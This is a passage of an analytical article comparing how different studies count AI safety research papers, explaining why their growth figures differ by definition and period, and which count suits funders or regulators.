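ETO defines AI safety research more broadly than Silva and Oduro but finds a smaller share, about 3% against their 6.4% for 2025. ETO divides by around 1.85 million AI articles, many of which use AI for other purposes. Nearly 200,000 articles, about a tenth of all AI research, are on AI and medicine alone. Silva and Oduro divide by papers at leading AI conferences, where research on the models themselves is much more common. Applying ETO's definition to those conference papers would give a far higher share than 6.4%.

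### From 38-fold to fourfold

ETO twice reported that safety made up 2% of AI research, but in its data that share almost doubled between 2017 and 2022. The useful comparison is therefore between a roughly twofold rise and a 13-fold one.

Growth in a count of papers has two parts:

growth in safety papers = growth in all papers × growth in safety's share.

In Silva and Oduro's count, the conferences grew by a factor of 2.9 and safety's share of papers by a factor of 13.0, so the number of safety papers grew by a factor of about 38. For ETO, the corresponding factors are roughly 2.2 and 1.9, which give about 4.1, if AI research grew as much between 2018 and 2023 as it did between 2017 and 2022. Most of the gap comes from the difference in how much safety's share grew, and only a small part from the conferences expanding a little faster than AI research in general.

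The years each count covers explain more of the difference. Silva and Oduro's count grew 4.7-fold from 2020 to 2023, then eightfold over the next two years. ETO's count ends in 2023, so it leaves out the fastest growth.

The definition of safety explains even more. ETO counts research on bias as safety, while Silva and Oduro put it in a separate ethics class, which grew from 318 papers to 1,213. Adding that class to safety in the published figures gives 352 papers in 2020 and 2,495 in 2025, so growth is 7.1-fold instead of 38-fold. The publications, years and total number of papers are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the definition.

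Because the periods differ in length, annual rates are easier to compare. In the table below, the row that includes reliability is an estimate that assumes reliability papers made up 7% of all papers in both years.

| Count | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, safety | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| Silva and Oduro, safety | 2020–2023 | 68% |
| Silva and Oduro, safety and ethics | 2020–2025 | 48% |
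| Silva and Oduro, safety, ethics and reliability | 2020–2025 | About 36% |
| ETO, safety | 2018–2023 | 33% |

Ending the narrow count in 2023 closes about half of the gap with ETO. Widening the definition closes nearly all of it. The two effects overlap and can't be added, because most of the papers that meet the narrow definition came out after 2023.

The match between 36% and 33% is partly luck. If reliability research rose from 4% to 10% of papers, the combined rate would be about 48%. The ethics class also includes 949 papers on privacy, most of which ETO would exclude. Removing them would have little effect on growth, because their share of the class stayed close to 22%. Papers on generalisation, which ETO would count, are still missing. Even so, two fields with very different histories clearly aren't needed to explain the contrast.

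It would also be wrong to attribute the whole contrast to robustness, since ETO's definition takes in bias and explainability too.

ETO and the tracker both have data for 2019 and 2024, which allows another check on how much the difference in years matters. Assuming steady growth in each country, safety output in ETO's leading countries grew about 2.6-fold and AI output about 1.8-fold, so safety's share rose about 1.4-fold. In the tracker's data, safety's share rose 12.5-fold. A large gap therefore remains when the years match, although the tracker's figure starts from only nine papers.

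Part of that gap comes from the rise of language models. ETO found more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%, or almost tenfold. A definition tied to the most capable systems will include some of this growth. If a fixed proportion of research on language models were about safety, a narrow count would have grown about tenfold without researchers giving safety higher priority.

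### Comparisons that hold more things fixed

The 4,317 papers that Silva and Oduro matched with Roytburg and Miller's are the best evidence of how much the definition of safety affects the field's measured size. Roytburg and Miller classified 1,882 of them as safety. Silva and Oduro classified about 678 as safety, little more than a third as many, and their total includes 164 that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics or explainability.

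This comparison is incomplete because it includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept. Any safety papers that their keywords missed would narrow the difference. The labels come from Silva and Oduro's screening stage, and applying their later test of centrality would have widened the difference.

The choice between the two definitions hardly affects a count of papers at ethics conferences, but changes it substantially at the large technical ones, where most safety papers appear. Silva and Oduro's ethics or safety classes included 96.6% of the matched papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference.

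In Toner and Acharya's study, readers can also change the definition while keeping everything else the same. Excluding the robustness clusters lowers the total by 40%. Their corpus covers much more than a few conferences, but the result applies only to the kinds of robustness they searched for.

Comparing the tracker with Silva and Oduro shows the effect of adding conferences, because the definitions are nearly the same but Silva and Oduro included seven more. From 2020 to 2025 safety papers grew 29-fold in the tracker and 38-fold in their study, but another 11 safety papers in their 2020 count would have removed the difference. By 2025 the safety share was 6.1% in the tracker and 6.4% in their study. The extra conferences made the count larger without changing the overall picture of the field very much.

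ETO's pages on safety and adversarial machine learning cover the same years and draw on the same database, and they show that the choice of subject can change which country seems to lead. Seven of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are American, with Carnegie Mellon University first. In the adversarial count, nine of the top ten are Chinese and the other is from Singapore. The two counts also use different methods, so some of this difference may come from articles that don't belong in the adversarial count.

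Nobody has applied the broad and narrow definitions to all of ETO's articles. A random sample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate the share of AI research that meets each definition. Separate samples from 2018, 2023 and 2025 would also show how fast the research meeting each definition grew.

### Choosing a count for a purpose

For a funder looking for gaps, totals for individual topics within a narrow count are the most useful figures. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, biological risk, and control (keeping an AI system safe even if it is trying to cause harm) combined, or 1.3% of their safety papers. They found 761 on interpretability. A funder who saw only that safety had reached 6.4% of conference papers might conclude that the whole field was well studied.

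These small numbers don't prove that the topics are neglected. The tracker's developers found 101 papers on the same four topics at only three conferences, partly because they included 2026, when many more safety papers appeared. Before deciding that hardly anyone works on control, a funder should also check preprints, workshop papers and company reports, which both studies leave out.

The adversarial total of tens of thousands of articles on attacks and defences suggests that the subject as a whole isn't short of researchers, but many of those articles may be about image classifiers. Someone considering a grant for research on protecting AI agents from malicious instructions would learn more from the adversarial-robustness and red-teaming papers in the narrow counts.

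A government deciding how to regulate hiring software or medical image classifiers should start with ETO's broad count. These systems can discriminate or fail on new data even if they are not highly capable, and a narrow count excludes most research on such failures. Narrow safety research also rarely examines systems in use. Silva and Oduro found that 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers.

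Even the broad count leaves out some research a regulator would want. ETO's definition excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and makes public-policy research less likely to qualify. ETO's total also combines so many topics that a rise could come mainly from explainability, with no increase in research on distribution shift. A regulator with a question about medical scanners would do better to search for medical imaging within the articles ETO labels as safety.

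None of these counts directly measures the number of people in the alignment community, though the narrow conference counts come closest. One researcher can write several papers a year, and a paper can have a dozen authors, most of whom normally work on something else. The tracker's developers found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers. This is a low estimate of the established community's share, since the developers missed some affiliations and their list of organisations was incomplete.

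A better estimate would count the distinct authors across those papers and how many of them wrote another safety paper within two years. This would separate people who have moved into alignment from those who published one paper on jailbreaks. The count should also include each author's earlier papers, because otherwise an adversarial-robustness researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots would appear as a newcomer.
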